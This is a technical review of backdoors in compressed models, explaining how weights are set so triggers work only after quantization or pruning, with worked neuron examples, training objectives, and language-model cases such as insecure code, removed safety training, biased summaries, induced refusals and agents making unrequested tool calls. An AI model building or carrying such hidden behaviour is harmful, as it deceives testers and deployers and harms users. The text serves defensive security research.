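# Backdoors in compressed models: how input triggers switch them on, and how to test for them

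## What backdoors, triggers and compression are, and the four cases to tell apart

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and can later switch on with a chosen pattern in the input. This pattern is called the trigger, and it might be a patch in an image or a phrase in a prompt. The target output is the label or behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

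Compression makes a trained model smaller and reduces the computation needed to run it, mostly by storing the model's numbers less precisely or by deleting some of them. This changes the model, often after it has passed its security checks. Some backdoors survive compression, while others depend on it because the attacker has built the model so that the trigger has no effect in the version people inspect but works in the version they run. In this report, "original model" means the full-precision model its publisher released, and "compressed model" means the smaller one that goes into use.

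### A backdoor in an image classifier and one in a language model

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish 43 kinds of German traffic sign in 32×32-pixel images. Their trigger was a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering less than 1% of the image. The classifier identified 96.0% of the test signs correctly without the square, but with it assigned 99.4% of the images to the same class, whatever sign they showed.

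The idea goes back to *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on signs without a note was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. A buyer who checked accuracy on held-out images would have accepted the backdoored detector, because those images don't contain the trigger, which here is the note.

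*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in text. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the target output was gibberish. In samples published by Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, the model continued the opening of a scientific paper with fluent text about drug doses for patients with organ damage. When the trigger was added to the end of the same opening, the model produced random words and symbols in several languages. As few as 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to create the backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A publisher can therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it. Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic leaves open whether so few documents would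 be enough for a more harmful one.

Clean accuracy, the percentage of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right, shows how well a backdoor hides. Attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs from outside the target class that give the target output, shows how well it works. Inputs from the target class are excluded because they should give the target output anyway. If they were counted, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Not everyone excludes them (the formula in Pandey and Ye averages over all inputs), so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

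Free text has no classes to count, so researchers define clean accuracy and attack success rate by the behaviour the trigger is meant to cause. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Clean accuracy was the share of outputs without the trigger that stayed in English, and attack success rate was the share of outputs with the trigger that switched to German. The model also mostly stayed in English when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so testers may not find a trigger by typing something close to it.

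### What compression does to the numbers

Training sets a network's weights, usually as numbers of 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer and a scale that many weights share. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, write the basic operation as

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

where w is the original weight, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring values that the compressed model can represent) and ŵ is the value that the compressed model works with. A full version also clips results that fall outside the available integers, which at 8 bits run from −128 to 127.

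Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635. A common rule gives that weight the integer 127, so the step between integers is s = 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.054 divided by s is 10.8, which rounds to 11, so the compressed model uses 11 × 0.005 = 0.055. A weight of 0.056 gives 11.2, which also rounds to 11. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pair, 10.8 and 11.2, to explain that a backdoor can hide in differences that the original model keeps and rounding removes. Every weight from 0.0525 to 0.0575 becomes 0.055, and an attacker can exploit this range, called the rounding interval.

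The rounding error is at most half a step, provided no clipping occurs (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021, *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*). But the step grows quickly as the number of bits falls. At 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so the step s is about 0.091, and the weight of 0.054 becomes 0.091, a change of about two thirds of its original size.

Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained model, with no retraining and little or no data. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt. It takes more effort and helps mainly at low bit widths. Nagel and colleagues find that post-training quantization is sufficient in most cases at 8 bits.

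Weights stay fixed once training ends, so their scale is easy to compute. Activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers, depend on the input. To set their range in advance, whoever compresses the model runs a calibration set through it and records the activations. This set is commonly a few thousand random training samples, according to *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021). If the recorded values run from 0 to 6, an 8-bit grid has steps of about 0.024, and the compressed model will clip a later value of 7 to 6. According to *Cat* (2025), a paper on reducing quantization error, some methods discard outliers before setting the range. Two people can compress the same model at the same bit width and get slightly different results if they use different calibration sets or treat outliers differently.

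Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little, typically the ones closest to zero. Deleting them one by one leaves zeros scattered through the matrix, which saves less computation than the number of deleted weights would suggest, so many tools remove whole groups of weights instead. Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In basic distillation, the student has its own weights, so a backdoor in the teacher can reach it only through the teacher's outputs.

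### Who checks the model, and which version they check

Gu and colleagues borrowed the term "supply chain" from manufacturing to describe the route a model takes from the people who train it to the people who use it. Tian and colleagues describe a chain with three parties. A publisher trains a model and uploads it to a public repository. A tester, perhaps the repository's maintainer, searches the uploaded model for backdoors. A deployer trusts that test, downloads the model, compresses it, confirms that accuracy has held up and builds it into a product. Although the tester and deployer both act sensibly, nobody has searched the compressed model for a backdoor. If anything, this scenario assumes more testing than was usual, since Tian and colleagues conceded in 2021 that repositories did not yet commonly test for backdoors.

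One original model can be compressed into many versions for different devices, so Ma and colleagues expect users to prefer inspecting the original once, before compression. Dardini and colleagues call the resulting weakness the "validation-deployment gap" and argue that this single inspection cannot close it. Quantization rounds a whole region of original models to the same compressed model, and they prove that two models in that region can behave differently from each other. At least one of them must then behave differently from the compressed model, so a good test result for an original does not by itself carry over to its compressed version.

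The supply chain for models has also grown longer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed download records from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that specialise in repackaging other people's models, including by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many deployers may therefore download a model that a stranger has already compressed and never handle the original.

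The attacker also doesn't have to be the publisher. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tampered quantization tool that plants a backdoor in a clean model while rounding its weights. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users attach to a model they already trust. Inspecting the original model alone would reveal neither attack. Tian and colleagues propose testing the model in the form in which it will run, which at least examines the version that could contain the backdoor.

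### Four cases

A test can use the original or the compressed model, and an input with or without the trigger. The table shows the result for each of the four combinations.

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Normal answers in all four cases | Target output, if there is an ordinary backdoor |
| **Compressed model** | Scattered changed answers from harmless drift; malicious output, if compression alone switches it on | Target output, if an ordinary backdoor has survived or a compression-conditioned backdoor has become active |

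**Harmless drift.** Rounding shifts nearly every weight a little, which changes some answers. An input on which the original and compressed models disagree is called a flip. Flips are common even when accuracy looks unchanged. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 decisions, 3.20% of the test set, with no measurable change in accuracy. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

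In **an ordinary backdoor that survives compression**, the trigger already works in the original model. Pandey and Ye's white-square trigger kept its 99.4% success rate on traffic signs at 8 bits and lost 0.1 percentage points at 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 4-bit rounding cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, but the trigger still succeeded 91.0% of the time.

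Compression sometimes breaks an ordinary backdoor, but it is not a reliable cure. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tests backdoors edited directly into the weights of models that process images and text together. In PaliGemma, one of these models, the backdoor kept a 96% success rate at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but the model's answers to inputs without the trigger also no longer matched those of the unedited model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), simulated 4-bit rounding stopped the exact target output in every language model with a recorded result. The evidence is limited, though, because only three of the six models in the main comparison had produced the exact target before rounding, the simulation was cruder than the quantizers people deploy, and the test did not show that the models remained useful.

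**A backdoor that needs both compression and a trigger.** This is a compression-conditioned backdoor, or a quantization-conditioned one when the compression is quantization. Write f for the original model and g for the compressed one. Let x be a clean input with correct answer y, let x′ be the same input with the trigger added, and let t be the target output, different from y. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, define the attack by four equalities:

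f(x) = y, f(x′) = y, g(x) = y, g(x′) = t

Both models are right on clean inputs. On triggered inputs, the original is still right, but the compressed model gives the target output. An ordinary backdoor that survives compression differs only in that the original also gives the target output on triggered inputs, so f(x′) = t. Real models satisfy the equalities for most inputs rather than all, so testers measure rates. Clean accuracy should be high for both models, and the attack success rate should be near zero for the original and near 100% for the compressed model.

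Such a backdoor is dormant in the original model, where even the trigger does not activate it. Some papers, including Pandey and Ye's, also use "dormant" for an ordinary backdoor when the trigger is absent, which is a much weaker property. Ma and colleagues built examples for two standard toolkits, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, with three network designs and three image datasets. On triggered images, the original models showed no backdoor effect, while the 8-bit versions gave the target output close to 100% of the time. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not help, because the weakness is in post-training quantization generally.

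*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compares a model containing an ordinary backdoor with one containing a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Both models had a clean accuracy of about 83% at full precision. The ordinary backdoor succeeded on 94.9% of triggered inputs at 32 bits, while the quantization-conditioned one became active only at reduced precision. At 8 bits, both succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs, so someone who has only the compressed model could not tell from these rates which kind it contains. The usual tests miss the quantization-conditioned kind because the tester tries triggers only on the original model and the deployer tries only clean inputs on the compressed one.

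**Compression alone can switch on malicious behaviour**, with nothing added to the input. Dardini and colleagues prepared English-to-Ukrainian translation models that showed no friend-foe errors at 16 bits in their tests. After quantization, the models swapped friend and foe in up to 85.02% of cases. The test messages were synthetic, and the researchers warn that such regular text may make the corruption easier to learn than real traffic would. The fault can only appear when a sentence mentions friends or enemies, but ordinary users type those words. A deployer can therefore catch it without knowing any secret pattern, by running the compressed model on plain military messages and reading the translations, if they think to test that subject.

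## How a trigger comes to work only after compression

Quantization rounds every weight by the same rule, whatever the weight does in the network. An attacker who knows the rule can predict exactly what rounding will discard, and can set the weights so that it discards the part that kept the trigger from working.

### Many original models, one compressed model

If stored values are s apart, the rounding interval of a weight stored as ŵ runs from ŵ − s/2 to ŵ + s/2. Each weight can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. The original models that round to a given compressed model therefore fill a box with one dimension per weight. Dardini and colleagues call this set a quantization behavioural equivalence class.

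The sides of the box can differ in length. NF4, a 4-bit format for language models, spaces its 16 values closely near zero and further apart for large weights, so large weights can change more without rounding to a different value. The box also depends on the scale staying the same. If the largest weight in a layer sets the scale, changing that weight changes the grid for all the others.

Their proof that two models in the same box can behave differently, which they call Proposition 1, takes four steps.

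1. Take any such box and any input. In a practical quantizer, at least some of the rounding intervals have a width greater than zero.
2. Choose a weight that has room to move and that affects at least one of the model's output scores for this input.
3. Hold all the other weights still and slide this one along its interval. The scores change continuously, so two positions of the weight give different scores.
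4. Both positions round to the same stored value. Two models with different outputs have become one compressed model.

In a classifier, the label changes too if the top class leads the runner-up by less than the scores can move inside the box.

This result holds even without an attacker, but it guarantees only that some scores differ, perhaps by a tiny amount and on a single input. It doesn't establish whether the box has enough room for a working backdoor, so researchers have had to find out by building some.

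### A neuron that fires only after rounding

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the mechanism. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, here 1.1. Four of its inputs are the pixels where the trigger goes, which are 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Quantization rounds the weights to multiples of 0.1.

| Weights on the four trigger pixels | Sum in the original | Weights after rounding | Sum after rounding |
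|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.26 | 1.04, silent | All 0.3 | 1.2, fires |
| All 0.34 | 1.36, fires | All 0.3 | 1.2, fires |
| Two of 0.24, two of 0.26 | 1.00, silent | Two of 0.2, two of 0.3 | 1.0, silent |

With all four weights at 0.26, the trigger does nothing in the original and works after rounding. On a clean input the four pixels are 0, so they contribute nothing either way and the neuron behaves as before. (Real photographs rarely have zeros in the right place, so a real attacker has to train the model to behave well on clean images.)

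With weights of 0.34, the neuron has an ordinary backdoor that anyone with the trigger could find in the original model. After compression, it is identical to the dormant version. To make the dormant version, the attacker chooses weights whose rounding errors add up. The last row is closer to a model without a backdoor, where some weights round up, others round down, and the errors largely cancel.

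Finer steps make this harder, because rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. Here that is 0.05, and four weights were enough to raise the sum by 0.16. With steps of 0.005, as in the earlier 8-bit example, the same rise would take at least 64 weights. That is still not hard to achieve in a network with millions of weights, especially as small shifts in one layer can cause larger ones in the next.

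Compression is unlikely to turn a trigger that almost never works into one that almost always works by accident. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, planted ordinary backdoors in 40 copies of AlexNet, a small image classifier, and then quantized them, which changed the attack success rate by about 9.6 percentage points on average. An attacker has to optimize deliberately for the larger change, and the vision literature contains two main designs for doing so.

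### Training both models at once

The direct approach turns each of the four equalities that define a quantization-conditioned backdoor into a penalty, and trains the model to make the total small:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), y) + ℓ(g(x), y) + ℓ(g(x′), t)

As before, f is the original model, g the compressed one and x′ the triggered input. The function ℓ measures how far an answer is from the desired one. Only the weights of f can be chosen freely, because g is always the rounded copy of f.

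Tian and colleagues use all four terms. Hong and colleagues omit the third, so nothing in their objective directly protects the compressed model's clean accuracy. They also sum the penalties over several bit widths, so that the attack works at all of those widths from one original model. Both teams simulate rounding during training, as in quantization-aware training.

Hong and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The backdoor succeeded on 96.2% to 100% of triggered images at 4 bits, compared with 0.4% to 29.3% in the original networks. The researchers appear to count images from the target class too, in which case even a clean model would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The originals that scored 9.2% and 11.3% on CIFAR-10 therefore show little or no sign of the backdoor, but a tester who happened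 to try the right trigger would notice it in the two that scored 22.1% and 29.3%.

The VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 had the highest attack success rate before compression, and it also behaved differently from the others after quantization. Its attack success rate was 30.8% at 8 bits, hardly more than in the original, and 96.2% at 4 bits. Someone who had tested only the 8-bit version would have learnt very little about the 4-bit one. The larger step size at 4 bits probably explains part of the increase. In the worked example from the previous section, a 4-bit step is 18 times as large as an 8-bit step.

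At 4 bits, these backdoors could also be more dependable than ordinary ones. Rounding cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in ResNet18, another standard network, from 98.3% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10. The quantization-conditioned backdoor in the same kind of network reached 100%. An attacker who expects a model to be deployed at 4 bits therefore has a reason to use this kind of backdoor, even if they don't want to hide it from a tester.

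The same training framework can produce damage that needs no trigger. One of Hong and colleagues' ResNet18 models had 93.2% accuracy at full precision but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which any accuracy test would catch. In another, accuracy fell from 98.9% to zero on one class but stayed at 92.4% on the others. A deployer would need to check accuracy for each class to understand what had happened. A third version of the attack targeted one chosen image. In all ten attempts on VGG16, the original model classified the image correctly and the 8-bit model gave the attacker's label. Overall accuracy was 85.6% in both, and no accuracy figure would reveal the attack.

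Tian and colleagues got more uneven results. They trained five models for each combination of three networks and two datasets, each with a different target class, and quantized them to 8 bits with PyTorch's standard tool. The average attack success rate for each combination ranged from 73.9% to 99.9%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 80.0% with a standard deviation of 37.2 points. Four runs near 99% and one near 6%, for example, would give those figures.

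The unevenness does little to protect a deployer, because attackers can quantize their own models before publishing, throw away the failures and release one that works.

### Planting the backdoor first and hiding it afterwards

Ma and colleagues also began with a joint objective but could not get it to work reliably. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 this way, the 8-bit model's clean accuracy fell and then fluctuated. Its attack success rate fluctuated too, and it was hard to find a point to stop training when both were high. They think this happened because the terms of the objective pull the same weights in conflicting directions.

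The toy neuron shows how this can happen. The penalty on the original model pushes the trigger weights down to keep the neuron inactive, while the penalty on the compressed model pushes them up. Near the edge of an interval, a tiny correction to the original causes a large change in the compressed model. If the weights fall from 0.26 to 0.24, for example, the original hardly changes, but the stored weights drop from 0.3 to 0.2, the sum in the compressed neuron falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the backdoor stops working.

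Their solution has two steps. The first plants an ordinary backdoor, which works in the original and carries over to the quantized version. The second retrains the original to classify triggered images correctly, while keeping each weight inside its rounding interval and each layer's scale fixed. In the toy neuron, the first step might set the trigger weights to 0.30 and the second might lower them to 0.26, but both values are stored as 0.3. As long as the limits hold, the second step cannot damage the backdoor in the compressed model, because every version of the original rounds to that same model. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the limits, the compressed model's backdoor success rate fell as the original unlearned the trigger.

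They tested nine combinations of network and dataset. After the first step, the trigger worked on at least 99.78% of images in the full-precision models. After the second step, it worked on 0.22% to 1.04% of images, which they attribute to the mistakes any classifier makes. Quantizing these models to 8 bits raised the rate to between 98.79% and 100%. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed within 0.7 percentage points of comparable models with no backdoor, both before and after quantization. The results varied negligibly across ten repetitions of the attack.

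| Design | Pairs of network and dataset | Trigger in the original | Attack success after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, Hong and colleagues, 8 bits | 6 | 0.4–29.3% success | 30.8–99.4% |
| Joint, Hong and colleagues, 4 bits | 6 | The same originals | 96.2–100% |
| Joint, Tian and colleagues, 8 bits | 6 | 91.1–98.6% of triggered images classified correctly | 73.9–99.9% (averages of five) |
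| Two-step, Ma and colleagues, 8 bits | 9 | 0.22–1.04% success | 98.79–100% |

The rows can't be compared directly because the teams used different networks, triggers and ways of counting. The two-step results still matter most for a defender's planning, because trying the trigger on the original model reveals almost nothing. They also help explain the TensorFlow Lite team's reply, since the attack relies only on rounding intervals, which any tool that rounds trained weights has.

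All these experiments used small images and networks of modest size. Ma and colleagues expect models with more parameters to be more vulnerable, though they did not test this beyond ResNet50.

### What the attacker has to guess

An attacker who publishes an original model does not control how others compress it. The two-step guarantee holds only for the quantizer whose intervals the attacker used, because a different grid can put the same weights on the other side of a rounding boundary.

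Quantization can use one scale for a whole layer or a separate scale for each filter (a small group of weights within the layer). Hong and colleagues found that a backdoor built for separate scales also worked with a shared one, but a backdoor built for a shared scale failed with separate ones. This favours the attacker, because popular frameworks use separate scales by default.

They also tried quantizers designed to lose less accuracy. Two that remove outliers left the backdoor's success rate at about 99% at 8 bits and 71% at 4 bits. A third, OMSE, which picks scales to minimise the rounding error, reduced it to about 25%. When they turned off OMSE's clipping of activations, the success rate rose to 88%. The clipping therefore seems to have caused most of the reduction, presumably because the trigger produced unusually large activations.

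Changing the quantizer can matter more than that. In one translation model, Dardini and colleagues found that the success rate of an attack built for 8-bit quantization fell from 83.99% to 5.12% under two 4-bit formats, but only to 46.33% under NF4. These results come from single runs, and an attacker can target the most popular default quantizer.

Changing only how a toolkit handles activations may not disable a backdoor. TensorFlow Lite has three 8-bit modes that round the weights identically but handle activations differently. Ma and colleagues built their backdoor for one mode, and it also succeeded on more than 99% of triggered CIFAR-10 images in the other two.

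**The calibration set** may also be unknown to the attacker. Tian and colleagues tried to make their attack independent of it by exploiting only the rounding of weights. To test this, they calibrated the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models with photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training data. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 68.7% to 96.1%, compared with 80.0% to 99.8% when they calibrated on training images. For traffic signs, the lowest average fell from 73.9% to 56.5%. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

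A plausible reason is that unfamiliar images set different activation ranges, which clip or blur the trigger's signal. Ma and colleagues did not see this weakness in their two-step attack. When they calibrated a CIFAR-10 model with 100 traffic-sign images, the backdoor still succeeded every time, while clean accuracy dropped from 92.69% to 90.89%. Calibrating with unfamiliar images may therefore lower accuracy without removing the backdoor.

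### Pruning instead of rounding

Pruning also maps many original models to the same compressed model, although it has no rounding intervals. Two originals that differ only in the weights pruning deletes become identical after pruning. An attacker can use those weights to suppress a backdoor until the model is pruned.

The toy neuron with four trigger weights of 0.3 fires with a sum of 1.2. If it has four more inputs that also become 1 when the trigger is present, each with a weight of −0.04, the sum drops to 1.04 and the neuron does not fire. Pruning removes these four small weights, so the sum returns to 1.2 and the neuron fires.

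Tian and colleagues applied their joint objective to pruning, using a tool that removes whole filters and sets how much to remove from each layer. When the attacker knew that the deployer would prune 30% of the model, the attack's average success rate ranged from 89.5% to 99.4% across the six pairs of network and dataset. Before pruning, the models classified at least 91.3% of triggered images correctly. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points, which the researchers consider normal for this kind of compression.

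A backdoor built for a 30% pruning rate often weakened quickly if the deployer chose a different rate. Tian and colleagues then trained models against a range of rates, from 30% to 50%. The attack's success rate stayed above 89% across that range, except for VGG-16 on traffic signs, where it was 65% at a 30% pruning rate. It also remained fairly high outside the range. Keeping the pruning rate secret is therefore a weak defence.

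However, the experiments assume that the deployer does not retrain the model after pruning, though pruning tools often retrain it to recover lost accuracy. The assumption fits deployers who lack the training data, but the figures provide little evidence about those who have it.

### Attackers who do not publish the model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls the training of the original model. In *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who only contaminates training data and needs no knowledge of the model that someone will train on it. The researchers find a suitable trigger by training a pattern generator alternately with a stand-in model. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on a smaller version of the ImageNet photo collection, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The model's publisher is also a victim,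 and can honestly report having trained the model in-house and found nothing wrong with it.

Attackers can also plant such a trigger through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. The server may be unable to inspect individual updates. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious. Over 350 rounds of attack, the trigger's success rate rose from 20% to 81% in the 4-bit version of the shared model but stayed below 20% at full precision.

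A developer who adapts someone else's model can also pass on a backdoor, though perhaps in altered form. Hong and colleagues took a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model and retrained only its last layer for CIFAR-10. The new model put 70% of triggered images into one class, though not the attacker's target class.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes QuRA, an attack in which a tampered quantization tool rounds selected weights to the farther of the two neighboring stored values. This can move a weight by almost a full step, while normal rounding moves it by at most half a step. In a toy neuron with four trigger weights of 0.24, normal rounding gives 0.2 each and a sum of 0.8. If the tool rounds up instead, the weights become 0.3, the sum is 1.2 and the neuron fires.

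The malicious code needs no training data beyond the unlabelled calibration images that the user supplies. It chooses weights that help the backdoor and do little harm to accuracy. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, picking weights at random instead gave a success rate of 2.1%, compared with 87.8% for the full method. The code also has to tailor the trigger to the model. An untailored trigger of the same size had a success rate of 3.3%.

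At 4 bits, QuRA succeeded on 78% to 100% of triggered images across three networks and three datasets. At 8 bits, raising the success rate lowered clean accuracy. In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the attack reached 95.3% success, but clean accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 53.4% after honest quantization, a drop that a deployer would surely notice. The exception was the vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, where the attack succeeded on more than 98% of triggered images even at 8 bits, with clean accuracy close to or above that of the honestly quantized model.

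To detect this kind of tampering, the paper suggests that a deployer who still has the original model compare the weights before and after quantization, looking for differences larger than rounding should produce. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest value, a weight that has moved more than half a step is suspicious unless clipping explains it. Some legitimate tools choose rounding directions to preserve accuracy, so a large movement does not prove tampering when one of those was used. The check cannot catch the kind of backdoor Ma and colleagues build, because the tool works correctly and rounds every weight to the nearest value. Requantizing the original with a trusted tool removes QuRA's backdoor but would activate theirs.

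### Distillation

Basic distillation gives an attacker less influence over the student, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the trigger never appears in the distillation inputs, those outputs may never include the backdoor behaviour.

Results for language models fit this picture. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors largely failed to pass from teacher to student. The suspected reason is that their triggers rarely occur in the text used for distillation. An attacker who anticipated that text could build a backdoor that did transfer, even if the attacker's guess only overlapped with it in subject area. All these backdoors are already active in the teacher, so testing the teacher might find them.

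The true counterpart of the quantization attacks would be a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher and becomes active in the student. Researchers have begun to work on this. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors in distillation, cites *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), which has the phrase "distillation-conditional backdoor attack" in its subtitle.

An attacker may not need to alter the teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teacher is clean and the attacker contaminates the images used for distillation. These images carry the trigger, along with other alterations that make the clean teacher give the target label. The student repeatedly sees the trigger with that label and learns to connect them. The attack remained effective when 10% of the images were contaminated, and the student's accuracy on clean images stayed competitive. Testing the teacher would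 not reveal this backdoor, because the teacher does not contain it.

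## Language models: when a trigger is needed and when quantization is enough

Most published attacks on language models need only compression, so the compressed model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. Most of the image backdoors described so far also need a trigger.

Bad behaviour that quantization alone switches on is much easier to detect, provided testers test the compressed model. If the model misbehaves on a share p of ordinary prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. One of the models below refuses 23.4% of harmless requests after quantization, so a tester who sent it 20 such requests would have a 0.5% chance of seeing no refusals. But if the behaviour also needs a trigger that the tester doesn't know, p is close to zero, and thousands of ordinary prompts may not reveal it.

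The tester still has to recognise the behaviour. Small models sometimes refuse a harmless question or write insecure code even when no one has attacked them, so a single bad answer proves little. The tester can identify these attacks by how often the model gives bad answers.

### Attacks that need only compression

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied Ma and colleagues' two-step method to language models. The attacker first plants a behaviour, then hides it while keeping each weight within its rounding interval. They targeted three formats that Hugging Face's software supports directly: LLM.int8(), which stores most weights at 8 bits, and two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. To cover all three with one original model, they kept each weight in the overlap of its three intervals.

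One target was StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code. On tests for four kinds of security flaw in Python, 70.5% of the untampered model's code was free of flaws. Before quantization, the tampered model scored 82.6%, which gives people a reason to choose it. After quantization, it scored between 2.8% and 7.2%, depending on the format. The usual benchmarks would not have revealed the tampering. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the quantized versions of the tampered model scored 19.5% to 20.9%, close to the untampered model's 20.2%.

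Other models in the study refused harmless requests with a plausible excuse, or inserted the word "McDonald's" into their answers. The McDonald's attack also succeeded on Phi-3-mini, which had been through safety training. The word appeared in 0.27% of its answers at full precision and in 46.7% to 72.3% after quantization.

An attack is easier to hide in some models than in others. In these formats, the largest weight in each block sets the scale, so a block with a few very large weights has wide rounding intervals. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. The gap in code security between the original and the compressed model reached 80.1 percentage points in Phi-2 and 56.3 in StarCoder-1b. A deployer can measure interval widths without running the model, but wide intervals only show that an attack would be easier to hide.

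Later work has kept to this pattern. For instance, *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes the same three formats and no trigger, but changes how the attacker trains the model.

**GGUF** seemed harder to attack. It is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running language models on personal computers. Its most widely used quantizers, the k-quants, store weights at 2 to 6 bits and search for the best scale and offset for each small group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore change the scale for its neighbours, so the attacker has no exact intervals within which weights can change without altering the quantized model.

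*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that approximate intervals were good enough. Some stored values change when the attacker hides the behaviour, but most do not, and the behaviour survives. At full precision, at least 99.7% of the code from Llama 3.1 8B was secure. Quantization cut this to between 13.5% and 20.0% when the attack was built for a single k-quant format. Extra bits gave little protection, as only 19.0% of the 6-bit version's code was secure. The attack was somewhat weaker when one full-precision model was built to work with nine formats at once, with 11.3% to 44.4% of the code secure after quantization.

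The same researchers also undid safety training in four small chat models, which complied with 0% to 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision and with 75.0% to 93.7% after 4-bit quantization. At full precision, both Llama models complied less often than their untampered versions. People who upload GGUF files are often third parties with no part in the attack, so an uploader's good reputation is little evidence that the file is safe.

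**Pruning** can also switch on a backdoor. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, tested the three pruning methods in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. As in the toy neuron with four small negative weights, pruning deletes the weights that mask the harmful behaviour. The attacker doesn't know which method the deployer will choose, but the three methods rank weights similarly. In most cases, pruning deleted more than 99% of the masking weights.

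Before pruning, the three models in the main comparison complied with 2.0% to 9.3% of harmful requests. After pruning, compliance varied widely and reached 95.7%, but the attack did not cause all of the increase. One pruning method, which deletes two of every four consecutive weights, raised compliance in an untampered Qwen2.5-7B from 7.7% to 29.0%. When another method pruned Llama 3.1 8B in the same pattern, compliance was 19.3% with the attack and 18.7% without it. A tester who finds that a model is less safe after pruning therefore needs to compare it with a clean model pruned in the same way.

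Quantizing the pruned model afterwards didn't help. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attack kept between 85% and 128% of its earlier success rate.

Dardini and colleagues extended the attack to two tasks where a wrong answer is harder to spot. After quantization, their tampered translators swapped friend and foe at a rate of 83.32% with LLM.int8() and 85.02% with NF4 for M2M100, and 55.96% and 82.27% for NLLB-200. A general quality check might miss this, because M2M100's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, fell only from 33.42 to 31.30 with NF4. However, the tampering had already lowered both translators' scores by 5 to 6 points at full precision, which a strict buyer might notice.

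Their second task was summarising political texts. A separate classifier scored the slant of each summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Quantization shifted Llama-3.2-1B to the right by 0.29 with LLM.int8() and 0.33 with NF4, and Gemma-3-1B by 0.22 and 0.24. The researchers had planted a right-wing slant and masked it with left-wing text, so the original model may not have been neutral, and the shift does not measure how far the compressed model leans from the centre. Because every summary may be accurate, a tester would find the shift only by comparing the average slant of many summaries from each version.

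### Attacks that also depend on the input

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built backdoors designed to activate only when the model has been quantized and the input contains a trigger. They targeted agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a web search or a payment system. These calls can take effect before anyone reads them. When the trigger is present, the quantized agent calls a reporting tool nobody asked for, inserts a marked value into an otherwise correct call, or recommends a particular travel company.

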